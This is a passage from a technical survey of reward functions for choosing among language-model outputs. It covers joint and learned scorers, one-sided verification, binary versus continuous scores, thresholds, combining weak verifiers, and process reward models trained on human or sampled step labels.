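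With 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the joint scorer chose a correct answer on 58.7% of problems from AMC12, a school mathematics competition. The best scorer that scored each candidate separately reached 55.2%. When Kim and colleagues trained the joint scorer's architecture on one candidate at a time, it did no better than a much simpler network, which suggests that the gain came from comparing candidates.

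Weighted voting gave no consistent improvement here, and it made one of the separate scorers worse on every dataset. In one case, the only right solution among 16 had the highest score, but the vote ranked more common wrong answers above it. The conflict with Montgomery and colleagues' results probably comes from the models that wrote the solutions. Their model was right on more than half of its AIME 2025 attempts, so agreement was good evidence, whereas a weak model often repeats the same wrong answer on hard problems. The joint scorer can learn from data how much weight to give agreement. When Kim and colleagues replaced the program that decides whether two answers are equivalent with a coin flip, the joint scorer's accuracy on one hard benchmark dropped by only 1.2 points, while weighted voting's dropped by 7.5.

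Joint scoring takes 0.006 seconds for 16 candidates, while a language model that reads them all and picks one takes about 130 seconds. But joint scoring needs the model's internal states, which companies selling access to closed models usually don't provide. Its advantage was clear only with 16 or more candidates, and the experiments covered only mathematics.

### Looking for errors before experts do

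Sometimes a human expert reads every solution the reward function accepts. Correct solutions to research problems are rare, and rejecting one is worse than having the expert read a few wrong ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore limit the share of correct solutions the system may reject, such as to 5%, and try to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

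If p is the share of candidates that are right, T the share of right ones accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted, an expert reads on average

1 + (1 − p)F / (pT)

candidates for each right one that gets through. With p = 0.02 and T = 0.95, accepting 61.6% of the wrong candidates means about 33 readings, and accepting 29.6% means about 16. The two values of F are the ones Nie and colleagues measured on proofs for the Putnam competition, first with an ordinary judge voting 16 times and then with their own method, OSVerify.

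OSVerify separates finding an error from confirming it. A model splits the solution in two, splits each half again, and looks for possible errors in the whole and in every part. The system then uses a second prompt to judge, 16 times, whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The rejection score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any suspected error receives. Averaging these shares would make no sense, because a single confirmed error makes a solution wrong however good the rest is.

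Using the maximum can also lead the system to reject correct solutions. If a correct solution attracts ten false suspicions, each with an independent 2% chance of being confirmed, the system rejects it 18% of the time. The confirming step therefore has to be very reliable. Nie and colleagues improved it with reinforcement learning, which cut the share of wrong Putnam proofs accepted to 10.4%. The gains were smaller on research-level problems, where voting accepted 64.1% of wrong solutions, OSVerify 42.0% and the trained version 37.7%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for the evaluation.

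They also applied the method, with stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found a mistake in each one, and human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after correction. The method also worked with a problem-solving agent to help prove three open statements in the Langlands program, a large research effort connecting number theory with other fields. This work used no proof checker, and experts confirmed the proofs afterwards.

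### How far learned rewards generalise

A scorer that works on new problems similar to its training problems may fail on harder ones, or on answers written in another style. The evidence on harder problems is fairly encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar head and a judge on grade-school problems only, and both improved selection on competition mathematics. The judge's lead over the scalar head was also larger on problems less like the training data, rising from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 3.5 on abstract algebra.

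Changes of format can make a reward model less accurate. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The second result is harder to interpret, since random words also make an answer worse. Llama models also tend to write fewer, more structured steps than Qwen models, so a reward model trained on one family's solutions may misjudge the other's. As with test suites, the reward model needs to be tested again when a new model writes the answers.

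Reward models trained on mathematics have had mixed results in other fields. Montgomery and colleagues trained a scalar head only on mathematics, then used it to pick the best of 32 answers to graduate-level science questions. This reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for a single answer, and was about as accurate as majority voting. Liu and colleagues report that a process reward model trained on mathematics also worked in physics and chemistry, but that its performance declined significantly in psychology and history.

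Broader training data helps, particularly for scalar heads. Lee and colleagues trained a separate scalar head for each of their 14 fields, and these heads did much worse in their own fields than one trained on all 14. Reasoning judges trained on a single field did only slightly worse than those trained on all of them, and sometimes did better. Reasoning judges also clearly outperformed scalar heads on medical and legal questions from other benchmarks, so they are the safer choice where labelled examples are scarce or the questions vary.

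Lee and colleagues tested whether outcome models' scores depend on the reasoning or only on how plausible the answer looks. They took mathematics solutions that recover from an error and replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, leaving the final step unchanged. Performance fell sharply, so the scores depend on more than the final step.

### Beside a checker or in its place

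A learned model can't improve the final decision when an exact checker is available. It can only help by choosing which candidates to check first if checking is slow. When no program can test the answer, as with an informal proof or a legal question, a learned reward may be the only one available. At least for questions with short answers that a program can count, it should have to beat majority voting, which needs almost no extra computation once the attempts exist.

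Most practical cases fall between the two. Several programs may pass a test suite even though some of them are wrong, and a learned model can then rank the ones that pass. The model's accuracy on all programs is a poor guide to how well it will rank these. The tests have already removed the obvious failures, so the developer needs to measure the model on wrong programs that pass.

Learned models can also accept correct answers that simple answer matching wrongly rejects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule-based program with 13 language models at deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, using 168 cases. The open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95% agreement, and using a strong model mattered most where answers were hard to compare. This use still requires a reference answer, so it mainly helps label data for an outcome reward model.

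A learned model can also write the checker. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), language models write small sets of Python checks from examples of GPT-4.1's outputs, and the checks often also work on another model's outputs. Unlike a network's weights, such checks are readable and take little compute to run.

When a model writes tests for its own code, the same misunderstanding can enter both. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counters this by training a coding model to write tests that fail on known wrong repairs. On a fixed set of repairs to real software, the trained model's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs, up from 73.0% before this stage of training. But only 41.7% of the repairs the tests accepted were right, most likely because the set contained far more wrong repairs than right ones.

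Selection still improved considerably. With eight attempts per issue, the original model's coverage was 46.7%, and it submitted a correct repair 33.5% of the time. After both stages of training, coverage was 60.7%, and the model submitted a correct repair 50.5% of the time. Its chance of choosing a correct repair when one existed rose from 0.72 to 0.83, and the rest of the gain came from writing better repairs.

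## Choosing between binary and continuous scores for finished answers

When several repairs pass the same tests, a binary reward gives them all the same score, so the system can only pick one at random. A continuous reward ranks them, which helps if the ranking is right. Two formulas from Iyengar make it possible to calculate how much it helps.

### Picking at random among the answers that pass

Suppose a system makes N attempts at a problem and submits a random one of those that pass. If none pass, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, T the true accept rate and F the false accept rate. An attempt is correct and passes with probability a, and it passes at all with probability s:

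a = T × p

s = a + F × (1 − p)

A passing attempt is therefore correct with probability a/s. At least one of the N attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, so

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The same formula holds if the system stops at the first attempt that passes, because that attempt is as likely to be correct as any other passing attempt.

The earlier problem has a solve rate of 0.3. If the reward accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.27, s is 0.34, and eight attempts succeed with probability 0.794 × 0.964, or 0.77. Coverage is 0.94, so when at least one attempt is correct, the system returns a correct one about 81% of the time. Further attempts add little, because the probability of success cannot exceed a/s, which is 0.79 here. Stroebl and colleagues observed this limit with weak tests.

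The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + (F/T) × (1 − p)/p)

The ceiling on success with a binary reward depends on the ratio of its true accept rate to its false accept rate and on how hard the problem is. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.05, the reward in the running example has a ceiling of only 0.32. Halving the false accept rate in that example raises success at eight attempts from 0.77 to 0.84, while a perfect true accept rate raises it only to 0.79.

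With a single attempt, the false accept rate does not affect success. The reward can only lower success, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to submit. Success drops from 0.30 to 0.27. Iyengar measured a larger drop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues chosen by people. An agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt, but only 25.1% when the system submitted only repairs that a learned reward scored at 0.5 or higher.

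Asking several times and taking the majority verdict can improve a binary judge. This raises the ceiling only if F/T falls, which depends on whether the mistakes repeat. Iyengar compared one call to a judge chosen at random from eight with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 percentage points. On competition mathematics, the majority accepted 2.6% more correct answers but also 5.2% more wrong ones, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 51%, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many.

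The formula applies to one problem at a time, and accept rates vary between problems. Using the average rates for all of GPQA, Iyengar would have predicted a gain of 10 points from the extra calls instead of 4.8. Applying the formula to each problem and averaging the results gave 4.6.

### Submitting the highest score

Suppose the reward also splits the passing attempts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The table gives the probability of each combination of group and correctness for one attempt.

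| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Low, but passing | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Rejected | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The first two rows add up to the 0.27 and 0.07 of the binary reward, so this reward accepts exactly the same attempts. The system now submits the attempt with the highest score and breaks ties at random. Iyengar gives its success as a sum over the groups b, from the lowest to the highest:

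P(success) = Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b/r_b

Here r_b is the probability that an attempt falls in group b, c_b is the probability that it falls there and is correct, and R_b is the probability that it falls in group b or a lower one. The expression in brackets is the probability that b is the highest group containing any attempts.

With eight attempts, the high group is empty with probability 0.81^8, or 0.185, so the system submits a high-scoring attempt with probability 0.815. This contributes 0.815 × 0.947 = 0.772 to the total. The system submits a low-scoring attempt with probability 0.149, which contributes 0.090, and a rejected attempt in the remaining cases, which contributes 0.002. The total is 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the binary reward.

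The next table compares three ways to use the same scores. The strict rule accepts only the high group.

| Attempts | Random passing attempt | Random high-scoring attempt | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Submitting the highest-scoring attempt is best in every row before the limit. With few attempts, this rule may submit one with a low score, but with many it becomes as selective as the strict rule. As the number of attempts grows, its accuracy approaches the share of correct attempts in the top group.

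All of this gain comes from the order within the passing group. If correct attempts made up 79% of both the high and the low group, the finer score would be worth nothing, and success at eight attempts would be 0.77 again. If the high scores went to the group that is only 60% correct, success would fall to 0.66. (How to detect a reward whose highest scores are wrong is a matter for the section on testing.)

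Iyengar made the same comparison on 22 attempted repairs for each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Submitting the repair with the highest learned score did better than using the best of three fixed thresholds, by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16.

### Ties between grades

Continuous scores are not the only ones that can rank answers. A judge can give grades from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, but the better of two long, plausible solutions often gets the same grade as the worse one. Kwok and colleagues avoid these ties with the expected grade described earlier:

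R = Σ P(g) × g

A judge model can score a finished answer by its expected grade, which is the average of the possible grades weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. The full score averages this expected grade over repeated evaluations and several criteria. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, each comparison paired a successful attempt at a Terminal-Bench task with a failed one. The usual single grade produced a tie in 26.7% of comparisons, while the expected grade produced none. Using the probabilities of 20 grades instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

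Averaging repeated grades also reduces ties. When the judge graded each pair 16 times, its average grades tied in only 5.5% of comparisons, and it was about as accurate as with a single expected grade. Averaging removes random variation between evaluations, but not errors the judge repeats every time it grades a solution. Splitting the question into parts helped a little more. Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether an attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right format and whether its logs were free of errors. Scores on each criterion alone ranked 75% to 76% of pairs correctly, and the average of the three scores ranked 78.3%.

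One of their examples shows where the extra information comes from. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two results. In the failed attempt, it compared its query with a run on an altered copy of the database. The judge usually noticed this difference but described it as minor. On a five-point scale, it gave both attempts the same grade in 88 of 100 evaluations and graded the successful one higher in the other 12. The expected grade on the same scale ranked the successful attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times, and with 20 grades it ranked it higher 77 times. Breaking the judge's ties by coin flip would have given about 56 correct rankings, so the differences hidden by the ties were informative, though noisy.

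Finer scores don't always rank answers better than whole-number grades with ties broken at random. Companies such as OpenAI often don't give users the probabilities behind a model's output, so Kwok and colleagues passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities to calculate an expected grade. The expected grades removed the ties and ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades, which tied in 10.9% of pairs. But their measure counts every tie as a miss. If each tie counts as half correct, the average result of breaking ties at random, the whole-number grades reach 80.4%.

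A better test is whether choosing answers by score solves more tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks in one attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 92.1%. Choosing among the five by expected grade raised the solve rate to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues chose among single attempts from three models. The models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and at least one model succeeded on 84.4%. The chosen repairs solved 78.2%, 1.4 points more than the best single model.

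The gain was larger on the AIME mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 71.5% for a single answer to 90.0%. An ordinary judge that graded each answer separately reached 83.3%. Finer scores can't account for the whole difference, because Kwok and colleagues also show the judge two answers at a time, and an earlier method that does this reached 86.0%.

Comparing every pair takes many comparisons, so the system uses a tournament. It arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any bias the judge has toward either position. The system then compares the leaders with all the others. With 20 candidates for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, comparing all pairs took 13,111 comparisons and raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.4%. A tournament with a single leader reached 65.8%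 with 2,570 comparisons.

### Combining tests with a learned score

Test suites also produce ties, which a learned score can break. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a coding agent that resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt. When the agent made 26 attempts at each issue, at least one was correct for 64.4% of issues. Individual models now solve over 76% of this benchmark in one attempt, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They are still useful for comparing rewards, because each reward was used to choose from the same 26 attempts per issue.

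For the test-based score, a second agent examined the project and wrote tests for the reported bug, ten at a time. The system first ran the project's existing tests and kept the repairs that passed the most. It then counted how many of the new tests each remaining repair passed. Submitting the repair with the highest count resolved 43.7% of the issues.

Jain and colleagues also trained a model to read the problem, the repair and the whole record of the agent's work, then answer "Yes" or "No" on whether the repair was correct. The learned score was the model's relative probability of "Yes". Choosing repairs by this score resolved 42.8% of the issues, and as with the test count, results stopped improving after relatively few attempts.

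The tests often didn't distinguish correct repairs from wrong ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the highest-ranked correct and wrong repairs. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, so they passed even on the original code. Others contained errors and failed on the correct repair too. A few misleadingly passed on a wrong repair and failed on a correct one. These were rare overall, but for a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests, enough to rank a wrong repair first.

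The learned score rarely ties, but Jain and colleagues suspected that it relied too much on the agent's commentary. In one wrong attempt, the passages with the highest attention weights included the agent's announcement that its fix worked. This is weak evidence, since a model can attend to a passage without basing its verdict on it. Retraining the scorer without the commentary gave clearer evidence, lowering accuracy only from 42.8% to 41.4%. Retraining it on the final repair alone lowered accuracy to 37.6%, so most of the loss came from removing the agent's actions and their results, which are legitimate evidence of whether the repair works. The commentary may still mislead the scorer in individual cases.

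To combine the two scores, the system keeps only the repairs with the highest learned scores and ranks them by

number of new tests passed + learned score

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so it can break a tie but can't make up for a failed test. Suppose repairs A and B both pass eight tests and have learned scores of 0.35 and 0.80, while C passes seven and has 0.95. Adding the learned score to the number of tests passed gives totals of 8.35, 8.80 and 7.95, so the system submits B.

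The combination resolved 51.0% of the issues. When there was a correct repair to find, it selected one 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the tests alone and 66% for the learned score alone. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-group example, with tests deciding what passes and a learned score ranking what remains.

The other parts of the method contributed less. Without the initial cut by learned score, the result was 49.8%. The cut probably helps by removing some wrong repairs before they can pass a misleading test. With only the project's existing tests, the result was 47.4%. Writing more tests was a better use of computation than writing more repairs. Going from 16 to 21 repair attempts per issue raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five rounds of test writing instead raised it to 49.3%.

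### When the order is enough

Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores. Squaring every score between 0 and 1, for example, never changes which answer the system submits.

Squaring the scores can change the result of a weighted vote. In the earlier example, three solutions ending in 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, outvoted one ending in 15 with a score of 0.9. After squaring, the totals are 0.66 for 12 and 0.81 for 15, so 15 wins. A weighted vote therefore depends on the size of the scores, and it helps if they are calibrated, so that answers scored near 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

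Deciding whether to answer at all depends even more directly on calibration. With the earlier penalty of four points for a wrong answer, submitting raises the expected score only when the answer has a probability above 0.8 of being right. A reward that gives 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time would lead the system to submit them and lower its expected score, even if the reward ranked answers perfectly.

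Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A reward that gives every attempt at our example problem a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but using it for best-of-N is no better than choosing at random. AUC measures ranking as the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Ties count as half, so this constant reward has an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC calculated over a whole benchmark can also mislead. Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem with a solve rate of 0.9 and one hard problem with a rate of 0.1, and the reward scores each attempt with its problem's solve rate. The AUC over all attempts is 0.90, because most correct answers belong to the easy problem and most wrong ones to the hard problem. But all attempts at the same problem get the same score, so the reward can't help choose between them. Iyengar found a smaller gap on SWE-bench Verified,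 where AUC was 0.79 over all repairs and 0.75 within issues. Best-of-N depends on the AUC within problems, while the AUC over the whole benchmark is more relevant to deciding which problems to leave unanswered.

Even within one problem, AUC depends little on how the highest-scoring attempts are ranked, which matters most when there are many candidates. In the running example, the binary reward has an AUC of 0.90 and the finer one 0.92, yet the finer reward raises success at eight attempts from 0.77 to 0.86 and the limit from 0.79 to 0.95. AUC averages over all pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, most of which are easy to rank, and the finer score improves only the few pairs in which both attempts pass.

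### Where to put the threshold

A threshold turns a continuous score into a binary one. The scores don't need to be calibrated if labelled examples are available, because a developer can use the examples to find the threshold that works best. The best threshold depends on the number of attempts. In the table of the three rules, the lenient rule succeeds more often with two attempts, the rules are about equal with eight, and the strict rule is clearly better with 16. Iyengar chose thresholds for SWE-bench Verified from a small labelled sample (see the section on testing). The resulting plan used no threshold with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

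The best threshold also depends on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar used 19 reward models with fixed thresholds to judge mathematics answers from a small and a large Llama model. With 16 of the 19, wrong answers from the large model passed more often than wrong answers from the small one. When the threshold for each Llama model was set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The large model's answers, right and wrong, generally scored higher, and adjusting the threshold corrected for that. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so developers can improve it only by writing better tests.

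### Turning many scores into votes

Thresholds matter most when a system combines several rewards. A score of 0.8 can be ordinary for one reward model and exceptional for another, so adding their scores makes little sense. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and judges. Weaver converts each score to a yes or no vote, discards scorers that give nearly every answer the same vote, and weights the remaining votes by the scorers' estimated reliability.

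Each scorer's weight comes from its true accept rate, T, and its false accept rate, F. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by T/F, and rejecting it multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F). Suppose 30% of answers are correct, so the odds start at 0.43. A good scorer with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 accepts an answer, which multiplies the odds by 9. Two poor scorers with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 reject it, and each rejection divides the odds by 1.5. The final odds are 1.71, or a probability of 0.63, although a simple majority vote would have rejected the answer.

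Weaver estimates these rates with very few labels. If scorers make mistakes independently, each scorer's two rates determine how often any two scorers agree, so Weaver searches for the rates that best match the observed agreement. A small labelled sample provides the overall share of correct answers. The independence assumption is the method's weak point. The eight judges in Iyengar's analysis, whose verdicts come from the Weaver data, often accepted the same wrong mathematics answers, and such shared mistakes look like agreement between reliable scorers.

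Weaver still worked well on average. With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, it chose a correct answer for 87.7% of questions across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Majority voting reached 72.2%, and coverage was 91.9%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested whether turning scores into votes loses useful information. They trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict correctness from all the scores, and compared four ways of preparing them:

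- leaving them continuous
- cutting every score at 0.5
- choosing a cut for each scorer so that its share of yes votes matches the share of correct answers
- giving a yes only to each scorer's top 15%

Continuous scores had a high AUC with enough labelled examples. With few labels, simple thresholds did about as well and were more reliable. The four methods differed only modestly in the accuracy of the answers they selected, though the top-15% rule did particularly well on GPQA. In a separate comparison of models trained on labelled answers, continuous scores beat binary votes on all five benchmarks, by 2.9 to 6.4 points. Continuous scores contain more information, but a system needs labelled data to learn how to interpret each scorer's numbers.

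The choice of threshold affected accuracy more than the choice between continuous scores and binary votes. Weaver averaged 79.0% with a threshold of 0.5 for all reward models, and 87.5% with thresholds chosen using labels for 5% of the questions. On GPQA, the same change raised accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7%. With labels for only 1% of the questions, Weaver averaged 84.5%.

### When a binary reward is better

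If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with formal proofs, a continuous score can't improve the choice between answers. A continuous score is still necessary when the goal is to minimize or maximize a quantity, such as running time, because some correct answers are then better than others.

Binary scores are also safer when a system combines scorers with different scales and has few labelled examples, because the extra detail in continuous scores is then hard to interpret.

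A binary score also lets a system stop as soon as an answer passes, while best-of-N has to generate every candidate before picking the one with the highest score. In the running example, a system that stops at the first pass or after eight attempts makes 2.8 attempts on average and succeeds with probability 0.77. Best-of-3 always makes three attempts and succeeds with probability 0.60.

A continuous score with a strict threshold can save computation in the same way. If the system stops at the first attempt that passes the threshold and gives up after 16, it makes 5.1 attempts on average and succeeds with probability 0.91. Best-of-8 makes eight attempts and succeeds with probability 0.86. When the learned reward is good and computation is limited, converting scores to pass or fail can therefore be better than ranking attempts.

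Early stopping saves less on hard problems, where few attempts pass and the system often uses its whole budget. Iyengar simulated it on CodeContests using measured solve rates and accept rates. Success stayed about the same, but early stopping used only 5% to 25% less of the budget because the models never solved most of the problems. Using the saved budget on other unsolved problems raised success by about half a percentage point.

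## Scoring reasoning that is not finished

Early stopping reduces the number of attempts, but each attempt still runs to its end before it gets a score. A trace can continue for tens of thousands of tokens even if a mistake in the second line has already spoiled it. If the reward function could score prefixes, a system could drop that attempt early or return to the last good line.

Many rewards can't score a prefix. A test suite needs a program that runs, which half a function usually doesn't, and answer matching needs a final answer. Hariri and colleagues note that programmed checks act on the part of an output that a program can test, such as the final answer, whereas learned models can score both complete traces and prefixes.

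A learned model that accepts prefixes may still score them badly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical traces in which a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. They cut each trace into prefixes and gave these to a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which reached an F1 score of 38.9, while a process reward model of the same size reached 78.3. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on traces with an error and the accuracy on traces without one. The outcome model's errors included false alarms in roughly half of the flawless traces. On complete traces, the two models performed almost equally well. When choosing among eight solutions, the outcome model averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks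 and the process model 69.3%.

### Valid steps and likely success

The score of a prefix can mean two things. One is whether the steps so far are valid. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. If the problem is to solve √(y − 1) = 4, squaring both sides is a valid step. Writing the equation down again is also valid, so a trace can contain only valid steps and never reach y = 17. Balcan and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't measure progress.

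The other meaning is the continuation value, the average final reward if the model carries on from the prefix:

V(prefix) = E[final reward | prefix]

The average runs over all the ways the model might continue, weighted by their probabilities. If the final reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

V(prefix) = 1 × P(pass | prefix) + 0 × P(fail | prefix) = P(pass | prefix)

A checker that scores complete traces only 0 or 1 therefore yields a continuous score for prefixes. V starts as the model's solve rate on the problem and ends as the reward for the complete trace. At each step before the end, V is the average of its possible values one step later, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the next step leads to a value of 0.90 with probability 0.8 and to 0.15 with probability 0.2, V is now 0.75.

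A system can estimate V by letting the model finish the prefix several times. If 6 of 8 continuations of a valid prefix reach a correct answer, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15. Halving that error takes 32 continuations.

If another prefix contains a sign error that the model often corrects, and 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.375 even though the prefix is invalid. Eight continuations are too few to separate the two prefixes reliably. If their true success rates were 0.75 and 0.375, the flawed prefix would score at least as high as the valid one in about 9% of repeated trials.

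A valid prefix can also have a low value if the rest of the problem is hard. The value depends on the model as well as the text, since a stronger model may finish from a line where a weaker one gets stuck, but the validity of a step doesn't depend on which model continues from it. Choosing which prefix to extend requires the value, while finding a mistake requires the validity.

### Checks that reject only hopeless prefixes

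A partial check is sound if it rejects only prefixes that no continuation can turn into a correct solution. Every rejected prefix then has a value of zero, whichever model continues it.

Some programs can guarantee that they never reject partial reasoning that could still lead to a correct answer. Suppose the task is to pick items from a price list that together cost exactly 100 euros, and the model writes its picks one at a time. A program adds up the prices so far and rejects any total above 100. This check is sound as long as every price is positive and the model can't take an item back. If the list also contains a voucher worth 15 euros, the check is no longer sound, because a total of 105 can still come down.

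A sound check can accept prefixes that cannot lead to a solution. For example, it accepts a total of 97 euros even if the cheapest item costs 5 euros and no solution is possible. The program could catch this case by also looking at the remaining prices, but to catch every such prefix, it would have to determine each time whether any solution remained.

The type check on unfinished code described earlier works in the same way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to steps made of fixed operations. Each operation has declared input and output types, and a program checks every step against them, so nobody has to label steps by hand. Such a check is sound if a mismatch makes the finished program fail and the model can't go back to fix the mismatch.

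Learned scores carry no such guarantee. A network may give a good prefix a low score because the approach is unlike anything in its training data. Sampling continuations can also mislead, since all eight continuations of a prefix with a value of 0.31 will fail in about 5% of cases. A low learned score is a reason to use less compute on a prefix, but it doesn't prove that the prefix cannot lead to a correct answer.

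Balcan and colleagues use "sound" in nearly the opposite sense, for a verifier that never accepts a wrong step. They show that a learner can achieve this only by rejecting every step it is slightly unsure of, including correct ones.

### Step labels from people

A process reward model usually reads a trace once, from left to right, and outputs a score at the end of each step. The score can't depend on later steps, so a step gets the same score whether or not the trace is finished. Training the model requires a label for each step, and the source of the labels determines whether the scores measure validity or value.

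In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had people label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to MATH problems. A step was positive if it was correct, was easy to verify and moved towards the solution. It was neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

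The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that their current process model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because the model must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

The process model then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Its choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this gap alone doesn't prove that step labels are better. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process model in place of human labellers and trained small models on identical solutions with different kinds of labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

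They attribute the advantage of step labels to showing where the error is. On a hard problem, nearly every solution contains a mistake somewhere, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" adds little information. Step labels also show how much of the solution was right.

Labelling rules differ in ways that affect the scores. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a rule from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues to identify the first step that is wrong or that makes the correct answer unreachable unless the model revises it. The second condition depends on how the trace could continue, as well as on the logic of the step. *AutoPRM* also marks every later step as incorrect, whereas Lightman and colleagues leave those steps unlabelled.

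### Step labels from sampled continuations

Having people label each step is slow and expensive, particularly for hard mathematics, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a model instead. It defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, the model completed the solution from that point eight times, and the final answers were compared with the answer key. The hard label is 1 if any completion is correct and 0 if none is, while the soft label is the fraction that are correct. The flawed prefix with 3 successes in 8 would get a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

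To test the labels, the researchers marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the hand-marked ones 86% of the time. More continuations lowered the agreement because they gave the model more chances to repair a bad step. If the model repairs a bad step in 5% of continuations, the chance of at least one success is 0.19 with four continuations, 0.34 with eight and 0.96 with 64. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If only 10% of continuations from a valid step succeed, all eight fail with probability 0.43, and the step is labeled 0.

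The method still produced useful scorers. The process model reached 44.5% accuracy on 500 MATH problems when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for majority voting. Its lead over the outcome model was only 1.7 points when the solutions came from DeepSeek-67B.

On one problem from a Hungarian school exam, the step scores dropped at a mistake that the outcome score did not reveal. A wrong solution gave the sum of six terms of a sequence as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The process model scored the step before this mistake 0.99, the mistaken step 0.53 and the later steps shown 0.38. The outcome model scored this solution 0.84 as a whole and a correct solution 0.73.

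Labelling this way takes a lot of computation because every step of every training solution needs its own continuations. *SCAN* (2025) treats the heavy computation and the large share of wrong labels as the method's two main problems.

### Which labels suit which use

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen also began with sampled labels. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, had models write six to eight solutions to each, and sampled eight continuations from each step. The process models trained on these labels were no better than a majority vote at choosing among eight solutions. They then compared three sources of labels, using the same 860,000 samples for the first two.

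| Source of labels | Training samples | First error, easiest set (F1) | First error, hardest set (F1) | First error, average of four sets (F1) | Accuracy, choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
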